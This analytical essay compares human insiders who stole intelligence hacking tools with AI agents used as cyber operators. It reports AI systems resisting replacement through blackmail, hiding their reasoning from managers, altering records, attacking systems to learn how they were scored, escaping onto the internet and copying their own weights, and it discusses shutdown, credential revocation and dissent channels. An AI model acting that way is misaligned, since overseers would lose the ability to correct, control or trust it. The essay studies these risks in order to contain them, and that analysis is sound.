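Deterrence depends on what a would-be defector expects to happen. In the simplest model, a person holds back if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance they see of being caught and punished, *L* is what they would lose, and *G* is what they would gain. The loss includes prison, but also a career, a security clearance and the respect of friends and family. An agency can raise *p* through monitoring, and courts can raise *L* through longer sentences. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does.

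Williams may have thought his own chance of being caught, *p*, was low, since he could see the network's logs and oversaw the company's inquiry. According to Zetter, when he sold his last exploit in June 2025, he knew that the FBI was investigating the theft and wanted to talk to him. If he expected to get away with it, a longer prison sentence would have made little difference.

Snowden gave up his career and his home, and named himself as the source within days of the first story. He avoided prison by leaving the country before the agency knew what he had done, so the threat of an American trial had limited force. Schulte kept defecting even in jail. While awaiting trial in 2018, he used smuggled phones to email classified information to a reporter as part of what he called an "information war", according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40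 Years In Prison*.

### Four sentences

Courts have punished insiders very differently. The table compares four men who took hacking tools or other secret files.

| Person | What he did | Who received the material | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | Stole the CIA hacking centre's development archive | WikiLeaks | Jury verdicts at three trials, including espionage and hacking | 40 years, including more than six for child sexual abuse images |
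| Martin | Kept secret files at home for nearly 20 years | Nobody, as far as the evidence shows | Guilty plea to one count of retention | 9 years |
| Williams | Sold eight exploit components | A Russian broker | Guilty plea to two counts of stealing trade secrets | 7 years and 3 months |
| Pho | Kept secret files at home for about five years | Contested | Guilty plea to retention | 5 years and 6 months |

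The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, calls Schulte's sentence the longest yet for an unauthorised disclosure outside traditional spying. Excluding Chelsea Manning's 35-year military sentence, which President Obama cut to about seven years, the next longest for a leak was 63 months. Even without the child abuse counts, Schulte's term is more than six times that.

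Harm explains part of the difference. Prosecutors said that the theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk. Schulte also went to trial, whereas most leakers plead guilty, and the judge cited his "complete lack of remorse". Prosecutors asked for a life sentence, arguing that he had meant to harm the United States and was closer to the spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen than to people who leak from "a misguided sense of the public interest". The Reporters Committee points out that personal spite was not technically relevant to his guilt, though it may have affected how the case looked.

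Martin's sentence is harder to reconcile with Williams's, because Martin got 21 months more for keeping files than Williams got for selling exploits to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. The charges explain some of the difference. Federal Times' *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents* reports that Martin's single count carried a maximum of ten years and that his plea agreement called for nine. Prosecutors charged Williams with theft from a company, although the judge accepted that his crime affected national security. They asked for nine years, but he received less. Williams had confessed when agents showed him the evidence, and had agreed to give up his house, 22 watches and other property.

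A would-be defector could not have learned from these cases that selling secrets is punished more heavily than hoarding them. The sentences may still have been fair, since a judge also has to consider the charge, the plea and the defendant's conduct, but the differences between them send a confusing signal to everyone else.

### The people who were deterred

When a court sentenced Martin in 2019, the US attorney said the punishment "should serve as a warning", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Less than three years later, Williams began selling exploits. The warning did not stop Williams, but nobody can tell from his case how many others it stopped.

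Court records can't show how well the threat of prison deters theft, because they include only people who were not deterred and were caught. Suppose that 10,000 people have access to secret tools and four are prosecuted for stealing some. The records would list the same four defendants whether nobody else was tempted or fifty others were tempted but held back because they feared prison. The threat of prison would have prevented no thefts in the first case and more than nine-tenths of them in the second.

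Comparing the number of thefts before and after a change in sentencing may not show whether the change deterred anyone. Thefts are rare, many go undetected for years, and an agency that brings in tougher penalties often improves its monitoring at the same time, so it could catch more thieves even if fewer people were stealing. Surveys would help little, because few employees would admit to having considered espionage.

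Governments can also try to deter buyers. On the day a judge sentenced Williams, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner. According to Zetter, this was the first use of a law against people who profit from the theft of American trade secrets. Sanctions may do little to a Russian firm that sells to its own government, but they can make it harder for the firm to find partners and move money abroad.

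### Lawful ways to object

Lawful channels for dissent give a person who believes their agency is breaking the law an alternative to staying silent or going to the press. In the United States, intelligence staff can complain to a supervisor, an internal oversight office or an inspector general, who investigates the agency from a partly independent position. Under a 1998 law, they can also take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through the inspector general. Everyone who receives the complaint has a clearance, so any secrets in it stay inside the system.

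A channel for dissent can only restrain people who want something it can provide, and Williams did not. Schulte complained to managers, but about his treatment at work, which is a matter for a grievance procedure. Snowden is the difficult case, because he says that he objected to surveillance and that the official channels would have failed him.

The House Intelligence Committee rejects this. It found no evidence that he had complained, and wrote that he was not a whistleblower under current law because he had not used the procedures. He knew that an oversight office existed, since the committee found that he had contacted that office's staff about his difficulty understanding the safeguards against unlawful intelligence activities. In the committee's view, the rules of the time would have protected him.

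Snowden's defenders answer that the protection for contractors was weak. The 1998 law covered contractors and set out how they could report to Congress, but it gave them no remedy if an employer punished them for doing so. A presidential directive of October 2012 barred reprisals against intelligence employees but did not expressly cover contractors. Congress gave intelligence contractors specific protection against reprisals in 2018, which suggests that lawmakers saw a gap. It therefore seems that Snowden could lawfully have approached the committee in 2013, as it says, but could not have counted on keeping his job.

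If Snowden had been protected from reprisals, his complaint would still have gone largely to people who had approved or accepted the bulk collection of telephone records. Secret court orders had authorised the programme, and the intelligence committees already knew about it. Federal appeals courts ruled it unlawful only after Snowden had made it public. A dissenter is more likely to trust a channel if the person hearing the complaint had no part in the decision and can change the outcome. Even then, a dissenter whose complaint fails may leak.

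### Agents with nothing to lose

A court cannot imprison an AI agent, and the agent has no clear equivalent of a career or a reputation among friends to lose, so *L* in the deterrence formula may be zero. Raising the chance of detection would then not deter the agent, though it would still help the agency limit the damage.

Some threats might still work if training has taught a model to respond to them, as it can to politeness, but they would not work reliably. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model traded shares on an inside tip, although its instructions indicated that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid its reasons from its manager. Most people would infer that ignoring management could cost them their job, but Martin and Mercer think this was not obvious to the model.

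Training is the nearest thing to punishment for an AI agent, because developers can penalise an action to make it less likely. Unlike the threat of prison, a penalty in training directly changes what produces the behaviour, the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on the model fearing anything or restraining itself. But the developer has to catch the behaviour during training, and the model may learn to avoid the action only in situations that resemble training.

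Agencies could also threaten to shut an agent down or replace it. The best-known experiments on this suggest that the threat could be dangerous.

### The blackmail experiments

In 2025, Anthropic ran experiments called "Agentic Misalignment", in which models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas. In the most discussed one, a model about to be taken offline and replaced knew about an engineer's affair and could use it to prevent the replacement. Other scenarios gave models a chance to commit corporate espionage, or to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

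Many of the models chose blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These 2025 models have all since been superseded. Anthropic called the set-up of its emergency-alert experiment "extremely contrived".

The rates show what the models did when they had a reason to resist replacement and a convenient way to do so, but not how much of that behaviour the threat of replacement caused. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same scenario without the threat, and separately without the model's assigned goal, keeping everything else unchanged each time.

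In April 2025, Martin and Mercer held that an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile "solely" because it faced decommissioning, a view they later dropped. The experiments are strong evidence against it. The view could still be right as worded, since a model may have resisted replacement because of the goal it had been given. But Martin and Mercer had based it on the models' lack of self-awareness, which did not reliably predict how the models would behave.

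Martin and Mercer also doubted that an AI system could keep doing harm after it was removed, as a resentful former employee can. This seems right if the agency cancels the agent's credentials and finds everything it left behind. In AISI's July 2026 incident, however, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### What later models do

Anthropic says it has trained the behaviour out of its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that the problem surfaced while the company was training the Claude 4 family, the first it assessed for alignment during training. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test.

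The company believes the original cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and determined to preserve itself. If so, the models were reproducing a familiar story about threatened machines. That would make the behaviour easier to correct, but a model that is following a story can still blackmail an engineer.

heise writes that the problem is now considered solved, which goes too far. Anthropic marked its own models on a scenario that it had already published and had good reason to train against. A model might also recognise so famous a test. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic looked more widely at simulated workplaces and found other failures. Models altered records, hid a change to computer code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. For a hacking unit, these quieter acts may matter more than blackmail, since an agent that alters records can mislead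 whoever investigates it.

Other developers' models vary widely. *TrustMI* (2026) tested six open models, whose weights anyone can download, in the blackmail scenario with a threat of replacement. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs, and the other five never did. The margins of error imply about 25 runs per model, so the true rate for each of those five could plausibly be as high as 13%. Some of the five are also small or old, and may have failed to notice the opportunity rather than declined it.

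*TrustMI* also adjusted the models' internal activity to try to change how much they trusted their users. A strong adjustment in one direction cut Qwen's rate of harmful actions from 76% to 8%. Adjustments in the other direction gave 92% and then 48%, though with so few runs those differences could be chance. Managers have no comparable way to reduce an employee's readiness to commit blackmail, but the uneven results suggest that developers do not yet have precise control over a model's readiness either.

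### Whether an agent has a motive

People describing these experiments often say that a model wanted to survive. Critics think such language misleads researchers. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into their animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory to test. In their view, research on scheming risks the same mistakes. For example, researchers could rely too much on a striking transcript in which a model reasons about its own survival.

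Martin and Mercer similarly call language models "bullshitters rather than outright liars", because the models neither know nor care whether their statements are true. They also note that AI systems do not act on grievances against their managers.

Chu, by contrast, calls the comparison with human insiders "precise". Chu argues that the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, as a misaligned agent has. That description fits Pho quite well, if he was telling the truth, but not Williams or Schulte. Chu also writes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows only because Chu defines the agent as one that behaves correctly in every test.

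The Hugging Face incident shows why investigators still find the idea of motive useful. METR found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. That finding is useful whether or not the agents felt ambition or resentment. It implies that agents may attack any system they believe holds information about their score, and that developers should guard those systems and design tasks that give agents less reason to look for them.

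"Motive" seems acceptable as shorthand for a pattern that researchers can test. If a model blackmails people when it faces replacement and stops when researchers remove that threat, it is fair to say that avoiding replacement drives its conduct. If it also stops when they reword an irrelevant sentence, that description is probably wrong. Researchers can easily repeat such tests on a model but could not run them on Snowden, whose motives people still dispute after more than a decade. An agency has less reason to settle whether the model has anything like a feeling, since the agency's choice of controls would rarely depend on the answer.

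### A critical path for agents

Parts of Shaw and Sellers' model apply to AI agents if the terms refer to conduct. The predisposition comes from training. The stressor might be a threat of replacement, conflicting instructions, or a task that the agent cannot finish within the rules. It might also be a task that the agent wrongly believes it cannot finish within the rules, as in some of AISI's July runs. The concerning behaviour is earlier overstepping in tests, and the organisation can respond badly by ignoring it.

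The main difference between human insiders and AI agents is how much time there is to intervene. Human insiders often go through months or years of trouble in which a manager could step in, whereas an agent can go from an ordinary instruction to a harmful act within one task. The agency therefore has to remove the pressures beforehand, by checking that each task can be done within its rules and by not telling an agent about plans to replace it unless it needs to know. These steps take little effort and would help whatever the cause of the behaviour.

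An agency could also give its agents a lawful way to object. If an AI operator found that its target seemed to be a hospital, or that it could not finish without breaking a rule, it could send a request to a reviewer outside the team running the operation. Separate software would pause the task and withhold the agent's credentials until the reviewer decided. The agent would then have an option besides giving up or overstepping, much as a person who can go to an inspector general has an option besides staying silent or leaking.

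A channel for dissent would need someone to consider and answer each request. When GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in AISI's simulation, it got only a vague automated reply, which contributed to the attacks that followed. A reviewer who gives every request the same answer, or answers too late to matter, is no more useful to an agent than Snowden expected his superiors to be to him.

Adversaries could exploit the channel by planting text that makes an agent stop and report a false problem. Agents might also raise so many trivial concerns that reviewers stop reading them. The agency could measure both problems in tests before relying on the channel. The channel would do nothing about an agent that conceals its actions, just as a whistleblower hotline was irrelevant to Williams. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent out of contact with its owners could not use the channel.

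Agencies would also have to decide who may see the objections. If only the unit that runs the agents receives them, it can retrain the model until the objections stop. Some human operators may refuse or report an unlawful order, and an agency that replaces them with compliant agents removes that check as well as the risk of a leak. Sending the agents' objections to an inspector general too would preserve some of that check.

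## Limiting the damage after tools or operators are lost

No agency can count on preventing every defection. When an agency suspects that an insider has taken hacking tools, it has to cut off the insider's access, stop using whatever the insider may have exposed, warn the companies whose software the tools attack, and work out what is missing, which usually takes longest even though the other steps depend on it.

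### Why the response depends on knowing what left

To revoke access, an administrator disables the insider's accounts and changes every password and key that the insider might have copied. This is quick if the employer knows who the insider is. Trenchant suspended the wrong man, and Williams, the actual thief, kept his access and sold another tool. When the CIA learned of the Vault 7 theft, the thief could have been almost anyone who had used DevLAN a year earlier.

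An agency has to stop using an exploit once outsiders have its code, because they can recognise it in their own networks and trace it to past intrusions. The agency also has to give up any attack servers named in the stolen files and decide whether to remove its implants before the targets find them. If it doesn't know which tools are missing, it can drop all of them, which ends operations that were still safe, or keep some and risk exposing the operations that use them. The CIA's judgement that WikiLeaks lacked the Gold folder mattered because, if it was wrong, WikiLeaks could have published a finished tool while an operator was using it.

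An agency that warns a software maker about a leaked exploit has to identify the flaw. The resulting patch protects the agency's targets along with everyone else, so the agency loses the exploit. An agency that is unsure whether a valuable exploit has leaked therefore has a reason to delay the warning.

Investigators estimate the loss mainly from logs, and they had few from DevLAN. The CIA task force's estimate ranged from the equivalent of 11.6 million Microsoft Word pages to 2.2 billion, which was too wide to plan a review of exposed operations around.

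### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The best-known case of an agency warning a software maker after a theft is the NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, relies largely on anonymous former NSA employees. They said the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Some officials had discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but one former employee called the intelligence EternalBlue brought in "unreal". Early versions often crashed the target's computer, so operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

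| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools, and US officials discuss what to do about the rest |
| By March 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue uses |
| March 2017 | Microsoft issues a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

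A former senior official told the Post that after the August release the Obama administration considered the exploits' intelligence value "degraded" and decided that the NSA should alert the affected companies. Microsoft patched EternalBlue in March, about seven months after the release. It needed some of that time to write and test the patch, and the NSA may not have known at first that EternalBlue was missing. But if the Post was right about the scale of Harold Martin's hoard, which investigators had found that summer, the agency had reason to treat EternalBlue as exposed well before March.

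WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. Its makers combined EternalBlue with code that let it spread between machines without human help. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and related services, and infected 595 general practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. At least 139 people had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, though no NHS organisation reported harm to a patient. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found and activated a "kill-switch" in the malware that evening.

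The UK government's *Securing cyber resilience* estimates that the attack cost the NHS £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million for computer support. The estimate is rough because nobody had systematically collected the costs, so the health department relied on assumptions, such as that the attack disrupted 1% of a week's care.

NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but it disabled whole computers by overwriting the data they needed to start up and find their files. The White House blamed the Russian military and said the attack had caused billions of dollars in damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced an indictment in October 2020, which remains an accusation. The announcement put the combined losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania healthcare group with two hospitals, lost its surgery,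 radiology and heart care systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites a security firm's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

The NSA's loss accounts for only part of this harm. Other people chose to build and release WannaCry and NotPetya, and NotPetya had a second way to spread. But EternalBlue gave WannaCry's makers an unusually powerful way into Windows machines, and they used it four weeks after it was published.

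### Why a patch did not prevent the damage

A patch protects only the computers that have it installed. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, told trusts to install Microsoft's patch. Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected on 12 May were running Windows 7 without the patch. The authorities had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the advice. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed, but it could not order them to improve. By the evening of 14 May, only 44% of general practices had applied the necessary patches.

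Other machines had no patch to install because they still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating. They made up about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment, and some were built into MRI scanners that only the supplier could update. Microsoft issued a patch for XP immediately after the attack. An earlier patch would have helped, though XP machines were a minority of the cases NHS Digital identified. According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have protected the infected organisations even without the patch.

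NotPetya could also reach patched machines. The US government's technical analysis, as reported by Tom's Hardware, found that the malware stole login details from infected computers. If those details belonged to a network administrator, it could use them to enter other computers on the same network. One unpatched machine could therefore endanger a network even if all the others were patched.

Secrecy made the patch seem less urgent. Microsoft issued it without saying what had prompted it. According to Fortune (2017), the company announced only late on the day of the April release that it had already fixed most of the leaked flaws. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that no senior official had publicly warned how serious this flaw was. Such a warning would have come close to admitting that the NSA had made the exploit. The government had still not acknowledged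 that the NSA had made it several days after WannaCry, according to The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to 'Wanna Cry'*.

The Shadow Brokers published a working exploit. If they had only described the flaw, attackers would have needed time and skill to turn the description into a tool. The NSA could have given computer owners years to patch by reporting the flaw when it found it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for "stockpiling" flaws that they then failed to protect. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Whether an agency should report a flaw depends largely on how likely it is to lose the exploit. An agency that reports a flaw loses intelligence even if no one would have stolen the exploit, so one that expects to keep its tools secret will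 usually wait.

### Plans made before a loss

The CIA's hacking centre had planned even less for a leak. The agency's task force found that the centre had neglected to prepare "mitigation packages", which are plans for responding if a particular tool leaks. A package might list the flaws the tool exploits, the operations and servers that depend on it, and the signs defenders can use to recognise it. It might also include a draft warning to the software maker.

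Without such packages, the CIA had to gather this information after WikiLeaks' announcement, when other people could already study the published documents. Some of the developers who knew the tools best might have left by then. A package would have shortened the time between learning that a tool was exposed and responding, though it would not have shown which tools were missing.

A busy unit has little incentive to write these plans, because they take developers' time now and help only if the tool leaks later. They also create a new secret, since a concise guide to a tool's flaws, servers and targets would be valuable to a thief. The agency would have to store the plans separately from the tools, or a thief could take both at once.

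### What a person keeps

An agency cannot make a former operator forget what they know, but some of that knowledge soon loses its value. The agency can move its servers and replace its tools, and what the operator knows about foreign networks goes out of date. Operators' skills last longer, as the former intelligence staff who worked on Project Raven showed. Pistillo and colleagues note that official guidance counts an insider's "special understanding" of an organisation as a kind of access. An agency can only discourage former operators from using that understanding, through secrecy agreements, licensing rules and the threat of prosecution.

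One person can do only so much harm with their skills, because they can work on only a few operations at a time and would need months to train anyone else.

### Stopping an AI operator

An agency can stop an AI operator within minutes by cancelling its credentials and shutting down every instance. It can move the work to another model just as quickly if one is ready. It should cancel the credentials first, because anyone who has copied them, including another agent, could keep using them after the instances stop. It should save the logs and each instance's memory before deleting anything.

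Fast shutdown helps only if somebody notices the problem. In the July 2026 incident, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. It announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). There were warning signs as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack, when OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026).

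Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and its owner needs five minutes to shut it down. The agent will take about 50 more actions after the owner decides to stop it. But if the owner needs 60 days to notice the problem, the agent will take 864,000 actions before then. Noticing the problem a day sooner would therefore prevent far more actions than a faster off switch would.

The agency must also control the machines the agent runs on. If an ECHOTRIBBLE agent is on an adversary's laptop and rarely reports back, the agency may have no way to reach it, though it can still cancel any credentials the agent holds for the agency's systems. The agency could also build an expiry date into the agent, but that is software too, so an adversary who captured the agent could try to remove it.

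### Agents that copy themselves

An agent could also leave the agency's control by copying itself to another machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) tested whether models available in May 2026 could do this. To succeed, an agent had to break into a vulnerable computer on a network, copy a model's weights and the surrounding software onto it, and start the copy.

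| Model doing the copying | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, so the highest figure does not show that Opus 4.6 could escape from Anthropic's servers. A model offered only as an online service normally cannot open the files that hold its own weights. An agency could keep the same barrier by running the model on a protected server and letting the agent's software contact it from elsewhere. Putting the weights on a laptop for a mission with no connection to the server would remove that barrier.

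The target computers in these tests had known weaknesses, so success rates would probably be lower on a well-defended network. The tests also measured what the models could do, and provide little evidence about whether a model would try this without being asked. But success rates rose from 6% to 81% between generations of Opus and from 0% to 33% between generations of GPT, and both developers have since released more capable models.

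A successful copy could repeat the process on another machine. If each copy of Qwen3.6-27B tried four machines with a 33% chance of success each time, it would produce 1.32 new copies on average, and their number would tend to grow. Defenders would have to block about a quarter of the attempts to bring the average below one, so that the chain would tend to die out. A model that succeeded 81% of the time would average 3.24 new copies from four attempts, and defenders would have to block more than two-thirds of them. In practice, the copies might soon run out of suitable machines. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one A100, but most office computers don't have such a powerful data-centre chip.

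An agency that found one unauthorised copy of an agent would have to search for others before it could call the incident over. Cancelling the original agent's access would not stop copies that had changed their credentials or moved outside the agency's network.

### Copied weights cannot be recalled

Someone who steals an AI operator's weights gets its skill and perhaps some of the secrets the agency trained it on. For the agency, this is like losing its hacking tools and its staff at once, except that it still has its own copy and may not notice the theft.

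Warning software makers would help less after the theft of a model than after the theft of an exploit. A patch makes an exploit useless against every computer where it is installed, but a stolen model could go on to look for new flaws. As the nearest thing to a mitigation package, the agency could have its own copy of the model search widely used software and report flaws to the makers so they could fix them first. This would be incomplete, since two runs of the same model may find different flaws, and many computer owners would be as slow to patch as the NHS was. The stolen model would at least become less valuable as software improved and newer models overtook it.

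No theft of a restricted cyber model's weights is publicly known, but outsiders have used such a model without permission. In April 2026, a small group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address and got in through an outside contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group based its guess on information hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

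Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. As far as is known, the group could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route the group used. According to Fortune, however, the group still had access when the story broke, about two weeks after the release. The incident also involved an insider in a supporting role, whose position at a contractor helped outsiders reach a model the insider was not supposed to share.

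### Guarding the weights from people

An agency that replaces human operators with AI agents still needs people to train the models, maintain the servers and fix the software. Some of these people will have access to the model weights. If a company supplies the model, its staff become insiders too, and the agency may have no say in how the company vets them.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee might get a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. Researchers also test versions of models that lack the usual safeguards, and these versions would be more useful to a thief. The agent might carry out the theft, but a person would have caused it, so testing the model for misalignment beforehand might reveal nothing wrong.

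Some evidence suggests that AI companies have repeated the CIA's mistakes. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices describe staff complaints that too many employees could see too much. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charge is unproven and doesn't involve model weights. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. It reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

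Some models are small enough to steal easily. Qwen3.6-27B has about 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is less than a third of the smallest amount the CIA thinks it lost, and it would fit on a portable drive like the one Williams used. Developers can protect larger models by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to send, which gives security staff time to notice. But this limit would not stop someone who could plug a drive into the server, so copying the weights should also require a second person's approval.

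### The cost of withdrawing a model

When an agency suspects one human operator, it can suspend that person while the others keep working, but if it suspects a fault in a model's weights, it has to stop every operator built on that model. Some may be mid-mission, and a sudden stop could leave implants running with nobody controlling them, or a foreign system half-altered and visibly broken, which would lead its owners to investigate.

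Suppose that an agency loses 1 unit of value if it stops one compartment's work and 50 if there is a defection there. Suspending a person is then worthwhile if the chance of defection is above 2% (1/50). The threshold may be higher for a model that works in twenty compartments, because a colleague can take over a suspended person's urgent work, but an agency that withdraws its only model may have nobody left to do so. If withdrawing the model still meant losing only 1 unit per compartment, the agency would lose 20 units and could prevent a loss of 1,000, so the threshold would stay at 2%. If the lack of a replacement raises the loss to 10 units per compartment, the threshold rises to 20%. Managers would then have a reason to keep a model running despite doubts that would have led them to suspend a person.

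These numbers are invented, and losing twenty compartments at once might do far more than 1,000 units of damage, which would lower the threshold again. The example still shows why a replacement matters, because an agency with a standby model or trained staff can act on a weaker suspicion.

Transformer describes an easier case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model after several incidents, including one in which the model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. The public was not using the model, so withdrawing it interrupted only the company's internal work. An agency with hundreds of live operations would find the same decision much harder.

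Pistillo and colleagues recommend clear protocols for containing a suspect model, revoking its authority and formally reviewing it. An agency could revoke authority in stages, first blocking new targets and irreversible acts, then handing each live operation to a person or another model, and stopping the old instance once its replacement had control. Staged revocation would suit a model that had made a worrying mistake. If the model was actively leaking exploits, the agency would have to cut it off at once and accept the damage to its missions.

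A standby model has to come from a different developer, or at least not share the suspected fault, and the agency has to vet it on the same work before an emergency. People can also take over, but operators who have spent a year watching AI agents work may be out of practice. The agency would have to give them real missions to keep their skills up, even when an agent could do them faster.
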